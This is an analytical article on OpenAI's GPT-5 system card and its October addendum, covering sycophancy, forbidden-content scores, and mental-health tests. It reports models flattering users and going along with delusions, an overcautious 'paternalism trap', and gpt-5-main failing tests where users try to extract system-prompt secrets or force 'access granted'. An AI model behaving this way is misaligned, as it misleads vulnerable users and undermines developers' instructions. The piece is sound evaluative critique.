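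OpenAI had a commercial reason to make the change. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict.

Too little warmth can also be a fault. In September 2026, *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all of them but increased an opposite failure, which the study calls the "paternalism trap". The rate of that failure rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in GPT-6 Astra and from 0.9% to 25.5% in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test of GPT-5 could not have detected this side effect because it scored only sycophancy.

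### "Advances the frontier on safety"

In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that "GPT‑5 advances the frontier on safety". It based this claim on "safe completions", a training method that teaches a model to give the most helpful answer it safely can instead of simply complying or refusing. The accompanying chart was for GPT-5 with thinking.

The claim is reasonable for the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Twenty-five specialists in defense, intelligence and security tried to plan violent attacks with the models' help, and in blind comparisons they judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 65% of the time. It also generally matched or beat o3 on requests for forbidden content.

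The fast model's results were mixed. On its older test of forbidden requests, OpenAI's recent models score almost perfectly, so OpenAI built a harder one from long conversations in several languages, modeled on real traffic. A grader decides whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules. On this test, the differences between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o that OpenAI discusses were:

| Type of content | gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o | Statistically significant |
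|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate | Worse | Yes |
| Sexual exploitation | Worse | Yes |
| Non-violent hate | Worse | No |
| Threatening harassment | Worse | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | Worse | No |
| Illicit activity, non-violent | Better | Yes |
| Illicit activity, violent | Better | Yes |

OpenAI credits safe completions for the improvements on illicit activity, where a request's purpose is often unclear. A question about how a lock works, for example, could come from a burglar or from someone locked out of their house.

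For sexual exploitation, OpenAI's researchers read the offending replies and found that they broke the rules but were of low severity. That is plausible, since the grader's verdict is the same for a mildly explicit story as for something much worse. But OpenAI does not say how many replies its researchers read or how severe GPT-4o's failures were. If GPT-4o's failures were equally mild, the fast model still got worse.

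OpenAI makes a weaker point about threatening hate, noting that o4-mini performs similarly, with a score of 0.724. But OpenAI itself lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, so o4-mini's score does not make the decline any smaller. OpenAI promised improvements in every category, particularly the two with significant declines.

gpt-5-main also got worse at following the order of priority among instructions. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the models, then those of users. In one test, a user tries to extract a secret from the system message. In another, a user tries to make the model say "access granted" when the system message forbids it. A company that hides a discount code in its chatbot's instructions depends on this ordering. OpenAI acknowledged the regressions in the card and said it would follow up with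 a fix.

In other tests, the fast model, gpt-5-main, made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o and scored 25.5% on a set of difficult health conversations, on which GPT-4o scored zero. It resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, about as well as GPT-4o. The evidence does not support calling gpt-5-main less safe overall. But a reader of the launch post would reasonably take "GPT-5" to include the model that answered most questions, and the claim was too broad for that model.

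Futurism went further and called GPT-5 "demonstrably a step backwards compared to GPT-4o" on safety, citing a study that used the API. In the API, "GPT-5" meant the reasoning model, so the study's results are weak evidence about gpt-5-main in ChatGPT.

### The October addendum

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 27 October 2025, compares results for the version of the fast model in use on 15 August with those for an update released on 3 October. OpenAI worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts and said that it reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

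The addendum includes two new tests, one for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and one for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Each score below is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Category | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
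| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.906 | 0.959 |
| Illicit activity, non-violent | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Illicit activity, violent | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |

Two categories showed significant declines at launch. Failures later fell by more than half in sexual exploitation but hardly changed in threatening hate. These results don't show whether the fast model had caught up with GPT-4o, because OpenAI left GPT-4o out of the comparison. The August version was also not the launch model, and was probably the one OpenAI had just made warmer.

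The August score of 0.273 on mental health means that the model broke the rules in almost three quarters of the test conversations. This rate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT failed users in crisis, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The older version was therefore bound to score low, and a newer one was likely to look better. The later *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that such tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. The design of the two new tests may be why failures on them fell by 90% and 95%, more than the 65–80% OpenAI claimed for the update.

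The result still qualifies the sycophancy figures. Going along with a delusion is one of the most harmful forms of sycophancy, and the fast model often failed on these hard cases a week after OpenAI had published its sycophancy score of 0.052. The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, also scored low when OpenAI ran the mental health test again in November, at 0.466, compared with 0.251 for the August fast model and 0.944 for the October one.

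The November results also show how much such scores depend on the test. The same August model scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in one document and 0.688 in the next. On hate, which OpenAI now reported as a single category, the fast model improved from 0.74 in August to 0.806 in October, and its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, reached 0.897. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly lower than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance, at 0.883 and 0.945.

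The October update made the fast model less accurate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI reports that right answers fell from 46% to 44% and wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%, but does not discuss the decline. The launch card gives the same 44% and 52% for GPT-4o, so by October the fast model had lost its small advantage on that test.

Neither document includes results for the order of priority among instructions, so they do not show whether the fix OpenAI promised in August worked.
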